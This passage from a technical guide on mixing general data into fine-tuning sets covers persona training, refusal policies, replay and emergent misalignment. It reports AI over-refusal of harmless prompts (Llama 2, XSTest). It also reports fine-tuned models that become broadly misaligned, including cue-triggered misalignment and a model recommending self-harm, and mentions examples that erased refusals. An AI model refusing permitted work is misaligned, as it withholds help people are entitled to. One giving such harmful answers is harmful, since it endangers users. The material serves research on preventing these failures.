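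| *BEYOND DIALOGUE* | Role-play | 40% | The character profile |

These shares are common practice, but none comes with a controlled comparison showing it is the right amount. They are also for different behaviors, so averaging them would be meaningless.

### A set for the mechanic

Assume the team wants the mechanic to be present in every ordinary chat but not inside the things users ask him to produce. He can grumble about a Python bug, but the corrected program should contain no grumbling. The team also wants a neutral mode for business customers. One possible set adds 880 general replies of about 340 tokens, close to the 50% token share in the earlier sweep:

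| Part | Examples | Voice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversations | 2,000 | Mechanic | Teach the persona |
| General questions, French, Python and long explanations | 600 | Mechanic, around a full and correct answer | Keep abilities and extend the voice to new subjects |
| Letters, code-only requests and structured data | 140 | Neutral | Show where the voice stops |
| Ordinary requests under a neutral system prompt | 140 | The initial model's own | Provide the neutral mode |

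The numbers are a starting guess, since no experiment supports this split. Neutral replies make up just under 10% of the examples, and each has a cue in the request or the system prompt. If the sweep shows that a smaller general share is enough, the team can shrink the last three parts together.

The 600 in-character answers need stricter checks than neutral self-generated replay does, because the instruction to play a mechanic may have made them worse. The team should have the initial model answer the same prompts normally and compare the two sets of answers. The mechanic's code should pass the same tests. His explanations can include complaints, but they should contain the same steps.

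The original conversations should also vary in length. Kuaishou's developers first trained on dialogues of 15 turns and found that the model got much worse after ten turns. They reduced the problem by mixing dialogues of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns, while keeping the total number of tokens about the same.

### Testing the voice, the leaks and the abilities

To measure the strength of the persona, the team can start with held-out prompts on unfamiliar subjects and then put pressure on the voice. Maiya and colleagues let the initial model give a neutral first answer, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". A classifier judged which persona the second answer matched. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect:

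| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With self-written reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This test suits the mechanic persona, which should persist even after a bland reply. The second stage seems to help, although it also gave the models more training.

Maiya and colleagues also appended instructions such as "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style" and counted it as a success when the model kept the persona. For many products, that would be a failure, because asking the mechanic persona for a neutral tone is reasonable and a model that ignores the request has become worse at following instructions. The team should decide which requests may turn the persona off and score those separately.

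To test for leakage, the team needs prompts where the persona's voice doesn't belong, such as requests for a bank letter, a translation, a file of structured data and a program with comments. A judge should look only at the requested text or code, because a blunt remark is allowed before the code but not inside a comment. The test should also include the letter about the gearbox and every kind of request under the neutral system prompt. Factual questions need a separate score for correctness, so that a rude answer from the mechanic still passes if it correctly names Hangzhou as the capital of Zhejiang. *RoleLLM* (2023) builds its training data with one method for what a character knows and another for how he speaks, and the same separation is useful in testing.

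The general panel should then cover French, Python, written mathematics and instruction following, along with tool calls if the product uses them. The team should run it in the mechanic's normal setting and under the neutral prompt. If Python scores fall only in the normal setting, the model probably still has the ability and the persona is interfering with it. In that case, adding better in-character Python answers to the dataset would make more sense than adding more answers in a neutral voice.

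The published recipes don't answer the team's main design question, whether general replies should be neutral or in the mechanic's voice, but the team can test this with three versions of the dataset. One has no general replies. The other two contain replies to the same 600 general prompts without a system prompt, neutral in one version and in the mechanic's voice in the other. For this test, the team should leave out the 280 other neutral replies, match the token counts and keep the number of passes over the mechanic's conversations the same. With three seeds each, this takes nine short runs. If both kinds of replies protect French and Python equally well but the neutral ones weaken the voice, the in-character replies are worth the extra checking. If the neutral replies leave the voice intact, the team can use the initial model's ordinary replies and avoid that work.

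## Adding general requests to a refusal dataset

Unlike a persona, which a team may want in every conversation, refusals should be limited to certain requests. Suppose the mechanic team also wants its model to refuse help with car crime, such as rolling back an odometer before a sale. It writes several hundred of these requests and pairs each with a refusal. If every refusal opens with an apology, the model can reach a low loss by apologizing no matter what the user asks. The initial model can already distinguish crimes from repair questions, but training does nothing to preserve that distinction because the set has no example where an apology is the wrong answer.

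The general data in a refusal dataset must preserve abilities such as French and Python and also teach the model when not to refuse.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) show that refusal can spread to unrelated safe prompts when the training set contains no general requests. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics, and they trained it with LoRA on about 40,000 refusals and no other data. After four passes through the data, the model refused 85% of manipulative test requests, up from 9%. It also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, up from 2%, although most of those prompts have nothing to do with politics. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, so those tests alone would have made the training look successful.

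### Requests on both sides of the line

Ordinary chat differs from harmful requests in so many ways that it says little about where the line is. A model that answers soup recipes and refuses anything about odometers would fit both kinds of data perfectly. Pairs like these rule that solution out:

| The model should refuse | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| How do I roll back the odometer before I sell my car? | How can I tell whether a seller has rolled back the odometer? |
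| How do I get into a parked car that isn't mine? | I've locked my keys in my car. How do I get back in? |

The two requests in each pair share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so the model has to base its response on what the person is trying to do.

### How the problem came to light

For its *Llama 2* report (2023), Meta trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 general helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Even with all the safety data, general data made up 90% of the examples. The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, and the average helpfulness score stayed constant.

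False refusals also rose, but they remained rare on ordinary requests, where the rate went from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta wrote to look risky, the rate went from 15% to 27%. One of these asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a candy, and the model warned the user about cocaine. Responses could also shift gradually toward refusal as safety data increased. When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the model trained with 10% of the safety data wrote one and added a caution. At 25% it first refused and then offered mild jokes, and at 50% it only refused.

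In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern at a scale closer to the mechanic team's. They fine-tuned base models with LoRA on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5. Harmful answers began to decline with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training set. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed with any number of safety examples. With 2,000, though, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

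Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I...?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than models trained to refuse such instructions. A refusal set should therefore contain both phrasings.

The full version of XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech, and violence inside video games. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, also made small edits to these prompts to create 200 unsafe ones, for example turning a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. They read every answer and counted partial refusals separately:

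| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B chat, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Mistral's model looks best here, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts, whereas GPT-4 refused all but one of them. Scores on safe prompts should therefore be read alongside scores on unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to models reacting to particular words. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts in which the context made a violent word harmless, including one about the game *Call of Duty*.

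### A few hundred close matches against thousands of ordinary requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) compare ordinary requests with near-boundary ones directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. For example, "Break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents" became a request about opening a filing cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had rarely refused anything. Training on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the harmless rewrites from 4% to 100%. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, the rate was still 71%.

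The next experiment used 248 of the rewrites, paired with helpful answers, as the general data and compared the results with those from training on about 22,000 Alpaca examples. All figures in the table are percentages.

| General data | Everyday requests refused | Math problems refused | Risky-looking harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
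| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| 248 harmless rewrites | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 |

The rewrites did far better on every kind of harmless request, with about a ninetieth as many examples. But strangely, the model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions refused 96% of grade-school math problems. Bianchi and colleagues also used Alpaca and saw no similar effect, so the supervised comparison may exaggerate how badly ordinary data perform.

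The same researchers' reinforcement learning experiment is more believable. With Alpaca, the model refused 7% of everyday requests and no math problems, but 98% of harmless requests that looked risky. With the rewrites, it refused 57% of those. This is what one would expect if ordinary requests prevent refusals in ordinary conversation but do little for harmless requests that look risky. However, the model also answered 25% of harmful requests with the rewrites, compared with 8% with Alpaca.

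Refusal rates also depend on how closely the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues replaced the rewrites with looser paraphrases, some of which dropped several details. With the loosest version, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 60%, while answers to harmful requests fell from 8% to 4%. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals that are worded differently.

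López-Ávila and colleagues tested paired requests, using a model as the judge. For each harmful political request, they generated a harmless one on the same subject, and they added 4,986 of these harmless requests to the training set, about an eighth of the examples. On a separate set of 1,539 pairs, the model's refusal rate fell from 33% to 4% for harmless requests and from 92% to 88% for harmful ones. For most products, reducing over-refusal by nearly 29 points would justify losing four points of refusals on harmful requests. The result comes from one topic and one training seed.

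A team could instead leave the model unchanged and reword risky-looking prompts before they reach it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested rewording on four Llama models, as well as instructing the model to ignore the risky word and adjusting its attention while it answers. All three methods increased compliance with safe prompts, but also with unsafe ones.

### The wording and source of the replies

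A team can also reduce over-refusal without changing the mixture. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 refusals, and varied only how the refusals were written. Most refusals in safety datasets open with a stock apology and then give a reason. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's compliance after training on different parts of the refusals.

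| What the 256 refusals contained | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 48% | 2% |
| Apology, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming what the user asked for | 80% | 5% |

Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Kim and Kim argue that a model can easily learn to attach a stock apology to surface features of a request, such as the word "shoot". A reason specific to the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", fits only requests of that kind. For the odometer requests, the refusal should explain that a false reading defrauds the buyer. It can omit the apology but should still make clear that the model won't help.

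For the harmless requests, the evidence again favors using answers the model wrote itself. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 general requests with answers from another source, and over-refusal on XSTest was 15%. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and a second model checked that they weren't refusals, over-refusal was 5%, with a modest rise in unsafe answers. Some of the drop in over-refusal may come from the check, since the comparison changed both the source of the answers and whether they were checked.

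That check is essential near the boundary, where the initial model may refuse requests it should answer. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples four answers to each risky-looking harmless prompt and keeps one that isn't a refusal. Its 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, but it refused all four times on 9% of the prompts. If refusals were spread evenly, that would happen on about one prompt in a thousand, so there must be some harmless requests the model refuses almost every time. Dropping these prompts would remove the cases where a helpful answer is most needed in the training data, so a person or another model should write those answers.

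The same gap can appear among the harmful requests. When López-Ávila and colleagues asked their model once for a refusal to each harmful request, it failed to produce a usable refusal for 20% of them. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%.

### How much safety data open mixtures contain

Developers now routinely include near-boundary requests in their training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added a borderline dataset to the safety data for these models and tried different balances of safety and helpfulness data for different model sizes. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data, reports that contrasting prompts, such as those in Brahman and colleagues' CoCoNot dataset (2024), helped keep its models from over-refusing. Ai2 also found that its safety data was largely independent of its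 other datasets, which suggests that a team can adjust that data without retuning everything else. *FalseReject* (2025) provides 15,000 harmless requests that look risky, with answers, plus 1,100 for testing, in 44 categories.

| Recipe | Safety examples | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, the range that sufficed | 500–1,000 | 2–5% |
| *Llama 2*, all safety data | about 100,000 | about 10% |
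| *Tulu 3* | over 100,000 | at least 11% |
| Kim and Kim | 256 | 20% |

The counts in the *Tulu 3* row come from *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a list of the supervised data for Ai2's later model, OLMo 3. CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the roughly 2.1 million examples, so the safety share is at least 0.5%, counting only that dataset.

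Reinforcement learning recipes can be very different. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. About a tenth of the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that look risky.

Some papers give 5% refusals as a rule of thumb. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), for example, credits Bianchi and colleagues with finding that about 5% is often enough for safe responses to most harmful prompts. But Bianchi and colleagues started with models that had no chat training, and a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests may need fewer refusals. The share of refusals also predicts over-refusal poorly. In Kim and Kim's experiments, refusals were always 20% of the examples, but Llama answered anywhere from 39% to 80% of the safe prompts.

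### Keeping refusals during other fine-tuning

Refusals can also be an earlier ability that new training damages. Zheng and colleagues' ten examples of absolute obedience wiped out a chat model's refusals, and less extreme data can weaken them too. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter checkpoints gave unsafe answers on two tests:

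| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think (reasoning), after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think (reasoning), final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO preference training, which followed supervised fine-tuning, raised the rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the supervised Instruct model.

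The general data may contribute to the loss of refusals. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found examples in OLMo 3's post-training data that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and measured a decline on safety tests after DPO. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that OLMo 2's preference data led a model to comply with some harmful requests, and noted that no simple wording identifies the behavior. A keyword filter would therefore miss the examples responsible, so a team that uses a public dataset should have a judge model read the replies.

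When the fine-tuning data are clean, the damage to safety can be small. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), Llama 3 8B had a harmfulness score of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 1,000 math examples, and 16.2 when a tenth of the examples were harmful. For a team that trains on its users' conversations, screening them may matter more than adding refusals.

The mechanic team should still include some refusals, since training on a blunt persona that always has an answer might make the model less likely to refuse. The evidence gives only a loose range for how many to include, and neither of the following studies tried to preserve refusals while training a persona. Zheng and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples in a model that had already learned to refuse, while Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 to teach a base model to refuse. As a first guess, the team could add 100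 refusals and 100 answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the 2,880 examples in its persona set. The team can use the initial model to determine which requests to refuse, then write the refusals in the mechanic's voice.

### A set for the car-crime policy

For the separate task of teaching the car-crime policy, the team could start with 4,000 examples:

| Part | Examples | Test it should move |
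|---|---|---|
| Refusals of car-crime requests, half questions and half instructions | 300 | Refusals of new car-crime requests |
| Harmless counterparts on the same subjects | 300 | Answers to the harmless half of held-out pairs |
| The initial model's own refusals on other subjects | 100 | Unsafe answers on a general safety test |
| Risky-looking harmless requests on other subjects | 100 | Full and partial refusals on XSTest |
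| General tasks with the initial model's own answers | 3,200 | The general test panel |

Refusals make up 10% of the examples, about the same as in *Llama 2* and *Tulu 3*, and each has a harmless request to balance it. The split is a guess based on the studies above, none of which tested this combination.

That 10% counts examples. If a refusal has 40 tokens and every other reply has 340, the refusals make up only 1.3% of the reply tokens, so the team should average the loss within each reply first or give the refusals a separate batch. (How the policy weakens when general data take up more of a fixed training budget is a question for the next section.)

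Refusals and harmless requests should also be trained with different losses. López-Ávila and colleagues used the next-token loss for refusals and a KL penalty for harmless requests. The KL penalty works for general tasks, but harmless requests that look harmful, and that the initial model tends to refuse, need the next-token loss on a helpful answer. The same is true of any other fault that replay would otherwise preserve.

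When a test fails, the table shows which part of the dataset to change. If the model refuses to explain how to spot a rolled-back odometer, the dataset needs more car-related counterparts, and another thousand recipes and French lessons probably won't help. If the model answers those questions but refuses to say how to kill a Python process, the look-alikes on other subjects are too few or too similar. To find out whether the look-alikes are worth writing, the team can replace all 400 with ordinary requests in one run and compare the results on held-out pairs.

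A judge model should score the responses, because a keyword search would count a refusal without a stock apology as an answer. Small differences on XSTest are weak evidence, because with 250 prompts and a refusal rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is almost 4 points either way. The team also has to choose when to stop training. In López-Ávila and colleagues' runs, later checkpoints often refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers, so choosing a checkpoint by either score alone would favor a model that does poorly on the other.

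## What mixing costs in the target behavior

General data can weaken a persona or a refusal policy by replacing target examples, which gives the model less practice, or by conflicting with what those examples teach. Studies of mixing seem to disagree about how much it weakens the target behavior partly because some replace target examples with general ones, while others add general examples and keep all the target ones.

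### Replacing target examples or adding general ones

Suppose the mechanic team plans three passes over its 300,000 reply tokens, or 900,000 tokens of training on the target behavior. If it caps the run at 900,000 tokens, each general token it mixes in replaces one of those reply tokens. If it keeps all three passes, the general tokens make the run longer.

| General share of reply tokens | Replacing: target tokens | Replacing: passes | Adding: total tokens | Adding: extra training |
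|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900,000 | 3 | 900,000 | none |
| 5% | 855,000 | 2.85 | 947,000 | 5% |
| 20% | 720,000 | 2.4 | 1,125,000 | 25% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 1.5 | 1,800,000 | 100% |

At 5% the two designs are nearly the same. At 50%, replacing persona examples with general ones removes half of the persona training, so a weaker mechanic persona wouldn't be surprising even if the general replies were harmless.

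Kalra and colleagues trained every mixture for 1 billion tokens, so more pretraining text meant less mathematics data, and mathematics scores were generally highest when there was little pretraining text. Dong and colleagues instead kept all their mathematics examples and added up to 86,000 chats, and mathematics scores hardly changed.

Adding general data without removing target examples can still weaken the target behavior. When OpenAI raised the weight on pretraining text but kept the number of reinforcement learning episodes the same, InstructGPT's predicted reward fell. Mixing in that text also lost some of the gains on TruthfulQA. When Shi and colleagues raised the replay weight to 4, one model lost a quarter of what it had learned, even though it saw just as many target examples. In both cases the general data must have interfered with the target training.

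The mechanic team can separate the two losses with one extra run. Suppose the persona scores 80 after three passes without general data, 72 after one and a half passes without it, and 68 after one and a half passes with an equal amount of general text. Of the 12 points lost, 8 come from halving the passes and 4 from adding the general data. Restoring the passes would probably recover most of the 8, but the team would have to change the general replies or their weight to recover the other 4.

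### When replay improves the target

Kotha and Liang found that mixing in general data can make a model better at the target task. They trained models of 150 million parameters on up to 4 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and then on 4 million tokens from a target domain. The targets were mathematical text, code and Flan, a collection of instructions with answers. In some runs they mixed C4 into the second stage and shortened pretraining by the same number of steps. This kept the amount of target training and total training constant, so the runs differed only in when the model saw some of the general text.

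Kotha and Liang measured loss on new target text and converted each improvement into data efficiency. A value of 1.5 means that fine-tuning without replay would need 1.5 times as much target data to reach the same loss. With the best replay share for each domain, the value was 1.87 for Flan, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. (One figure caption in the paper attributes the 1.87 to mathematics instead.) They had also tuned the baseline without replay, adjusting its learning rate and the number of times it repeated the target data.

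They offer two hypotheses for the gain. The first is that the loss spikes during the first few steps of fine-tuning, when the data suddenly change, and replay makes the change less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. The second is that replay reduces overfitting. With few target examples, a model can fit accidental features that don't carry over to new examples, and general data limit this.

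Kotha and Liang illustrate overfitting with a linear regression that has 400 unknown coefficients. They fit it first to plenty of data from a general task and then to a few noisy points from a slightly different task. When there are fewer new points than coefficients, the fit can be worse than random guessing, and mixing in points from the general task (replay) reduces the error considerably. An ordinary penalty on large coefficients reduced it even more in this toy problem. In language models, the closest equivalent is weight decay, which helped less than replay, so the analogy is limited.

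Mixing in general data also improved accuracy on the target task in models of a more practical size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained to navigate websites on recorded demonstrations alone, reached 32.9% accuracy. Adding general instruction data improved this by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another web navigation dataset did. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learning Basque, general web text improved accuracy on a reasoning test by up to 2%.

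The benefit seems to depend on how scarce the target data are, because a model with plenty of new target text doesn't need general text to keep it from overfitting. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code into pretraining, replay during the second stage no longer helped and sometimes hurt. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which general text replaced target text. With about 60 billion tokens of German, enough that no model had to repeat any, a larger share of German always gave a lower loss on German.

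The mechanic's 2,000 conversations are a small set, which makes a gain more plausible. But the general data in these experiments didn't contradict the target, since web text doesn't teach a model to navigate a website badly. A polite answer about soup does teach the model to answer without the mechanic's voice. Kotha and Liang's result is therefore a good reason to expect little harm from general data unrelated to the target behavior, but a weaker one for neutral replies in a persona set.

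### Company documents and chat

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes an experiment in which general data did seem to weaken the target behavior. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a chat model, on different mixtures of documents and chat. The chat data was self-generated replay, made by having Qwen3-8B answer Tulu 3 prompts.

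| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 18% | 85% |
| 100% documents | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Thinking Machines gives exact scores only for these two mixtures. In the others it tried, knowledge rose with the share of documents. Mixtures with at least 30% chat data preserved most of the instruction following, but no mixture preserved all of it.

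Mixing in chat data kept the IFEval score 34 points higher but reduced the gain in company knowledge from 25 points to 18, or by 28%. If both runs were equally long, the mixed run saw 30% fewer document tokens, which could account for most of the reduction. Thinking Machines doesn't report whether it kept the amount of document training constant, so the experiment can't show whether the chat data interfered with learning from the documents or only replaced some of them.

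The last row suggests that the model had learned more than its 36% score reflected. In the distillation stage, the fine-tuned model answered Tulu 3 prompts, and training penalized each token that the teacher, the original Qwen3-8B, rated less likely than the fine-tuned model did. This stage used no company documents, yet the knowledge score rose by 5 points. Part of the earlier shortfall was therefore probably trouble answering questions, although some of the 5-point gain could be chance.

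Distillation would be riskier for a persona than for company facts. The facts don't conflict with how Qwen ordinarily answers, but the mechanic's voice does, and a teacher that never sounds like a mechanic would penalize the words that make him recognizable. The team could limit this stage to conversations under the neutral system prompt, or instruct the teacher to play the mechanic. Thinking Machines didn't test either change.

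Self-generated replay may also weaken instruction following. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B only on its own answers, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. A possible cause is the sampling noise in next-token training, which shifts the model slightly at each update, so the saved answers no longer match what it would generate. A KL penalty that uses the full next-token probabilities should avoid the initial drift.

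### A behavior can narrow without weakening

An average persona score can hide what kind of loss has occurred. Suppose the model without general data scores 90 for the mechanic's voice on cars and 80 on other subjects, and the team tries two mixtures:

| Mixture | Cars | Other subjects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general data | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| First mixture | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Second mixture | 88 | 42 | 65 |

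The first mixture weakened the mechanic persona in every kind of conversation. The second narrowed the persona, which is almost intact in conversations like those in the target data but has half disappeared elsewhere. More training on the same car conversations might help the first model but would do little for the second.

The best evidence on narrowing comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend self-harm when asked an everyday question. Researchers in this area count it as a success if general data keep the bad behavior from spreading, but the same effect would be a drawback for a persona that should be present everywhere.

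Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in each of four fields. They repeated the training with 5% more examples, about 270 harmless requests with helpful answers from a public dataset. This is an adding design, so the model saw all the target examples in both runs. Another version used a KL penalty on the target examples instead of general data. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned.

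| Target data | Unrelated questions: target only | With 5% general data | With KL penalty | Same field: target only | With 5% general data | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 25.7 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 21.2 | 8.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 6.6 |

The general data reduced bad answers to unrelated questions by about 87% on average and barely changed the behavior in the target field. The KL penalty also kept the behavior from spreading, but it weakened the behavior in the target field by 31% to 62%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern is the same in all four fields.

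Kaczér and colleagues found a similar result on a harmless task, in which the model learned to simplify algebra where symbols such as "+" had swapped meanings. On the three levels with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, and adding 5% general data gave 29% to 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. A team that uses KL should therefore compute it on the general replies, where it wants the model to stay the same, and not on the mechanic's replies.

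As Kaczér and colleagues added more of the public dataset, more of the model's answers to unrelated questions became incoherent. In the security runs, adding 5% raised the share of incoherent answers from 19% to 26%. When the initial model wrote the answers to the same kind of prompts, the share was 17%, and adding more of these answers didn't raise it. This is another advantage of self-generated replay.

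They also found a way to choose general examples that confine a behavior more effectively. For each candidate, they compared the loss of deliberately misaligned models with the loss of the aligned model, and picked the examples with the largest relative gap. After they removed refusals, these examples reduced bad answers to unrelated questions by 94%. A team could use the same method with its persona model, but only if it wants to confine the persona, because the method would select the general replies that differ most from what the mechanic would say, which are the most likely to remove his voice from ordinary conversation.

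The topic of the general data can matter too. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic tastes, which also made it misaligned. They mixed in ordinary instructions at shares of 1% to 33%, with the highest share adding 50% more examples. Answers in which the model described itself reduced misalignment more than the ordinary instructions did. They had noticed that misaligned models often stopped giving a consistent answer to "Who are you?", which may explain why. The mechanic team should therefore be careful with general replies about the model's identity, because even a few might affect how widely the persona applies.

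### Whether mixing removes the behavior or makes it conditional

The unrelated questions in these tests look nothing like the training data, so a low score on them could mean either that the model has lost the broad behavior or that it still has the behavior but shows it only when something in the prompt resembles the target data.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this with a set of recipes. Fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were normal. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes and then asked it questions that had nothing to do with cooking. On the standard questions it never gave a misaligned answer, and its score on TruthfulQA matched the original model's. But small changes to the questions brought the misalignment back:

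| Standard question | Misaligned | Changed question | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | Making a quick buck in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Feeling bored on a road trip | 0% | Feeling bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Inviting historical figures to dinner | 0% | Inviting them to a seafood dinner | 1.4% |

None of these questions was a request for a recipe, so the model had learned a broader bad character and connected it with the sea, rather than only learning to poison fish dishes.

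Their second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, using prompts from a public dataset and answers from GPT-4.1. The researchers asked general questions either normally or with a system prompt that told the model to answer in a Python string, which resembles the format of the code data. Asked normally, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. Under the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0% at 90% insecure code and 22.3% at 20%, so raising the share of ordinary chat from 10% to 80% removed very little of the behavior. GPT-4.1's rate fell further, from 43.3% to 31.2%.

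The order of training made a large difference. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary chats, the rate under the coding prompt was only 0.41%. That is about ten times the rate without the prompt, so some of the behavior remained, but the chats had removed most of it even under the prompt where mixing had preserved it. For a team that wants to keep a target behavior, this supports mixing in general data over training on it separately at the end.

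Fish seem to have served as a cue here, much as Python could for a mechanic persona whose neutral replies are all about code. The general data don't penalize behavior that the model shows only when the cue is present. None of these experiments trained an ordinary persona, so how strongly one would narrow is unknown.

The team should therefore test the persona on prompts that change the subject and the style separately, then together. It could ask about cars in a long, formal message, then about taxes in the short, casual style of the original conversations, and then about taxes in a formal message. If the persona appears only when the style matches, the model has tied it to the style and not to the subject. For the car-crime policy, the team should vary the wording, the language and the point in the conversation where the request appears. A model could refuse every direct question about odometers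 and still help when the request comes as step four of a sales checklist.

Unwanted side effects of the target data need the same kind of test. Suppose some of the mechanic's conversations contain careless safety advice, such as working under a car held up only by a jack. With general data in the mixture, the model might answer carefully on a standard safety test but carelessly whenever a question sounds like it came from a garage. The team should ask questions about medicine, electricity and money in the mechanic's setting before concluding that the general data have solved the problem. It should also correct or remove the careless conversations, because in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code were still misaligned under the coding prompt.

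### Traces inside the model

Mixing also changes what researchers can see inside a fine-tuned model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, before and after narrow fine-tuning. They ran both versions on the same 10,000 web texts, which were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences.

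This average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request, it wrote about cake recipes. They also gave such readings to an AI agent that had to work out what a model had been trained on. With five chances to question the model, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 chances.

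Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by favoring baking regardless of the input. When they removed the trace from the activations, the loss on the target data rose for all three models they tested. For two of them, the loss on ordinary web text fell, so the constant bias towards baking had made their predictions on that text somewhat worse.

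They then mixed web text into the fine-tuning data, keeping the same 40,000 target documents and increasing the web text to 80,000 samples.

| Web texts per target document | Share of samples | Effect on the traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | Clearly weaker in all three models, and gone in one |
| 1 | 50% | Agents could no longer reliably name the subject |
| 2 | 67% | Adding the difference had almost no effect on the subject of the model's answers |

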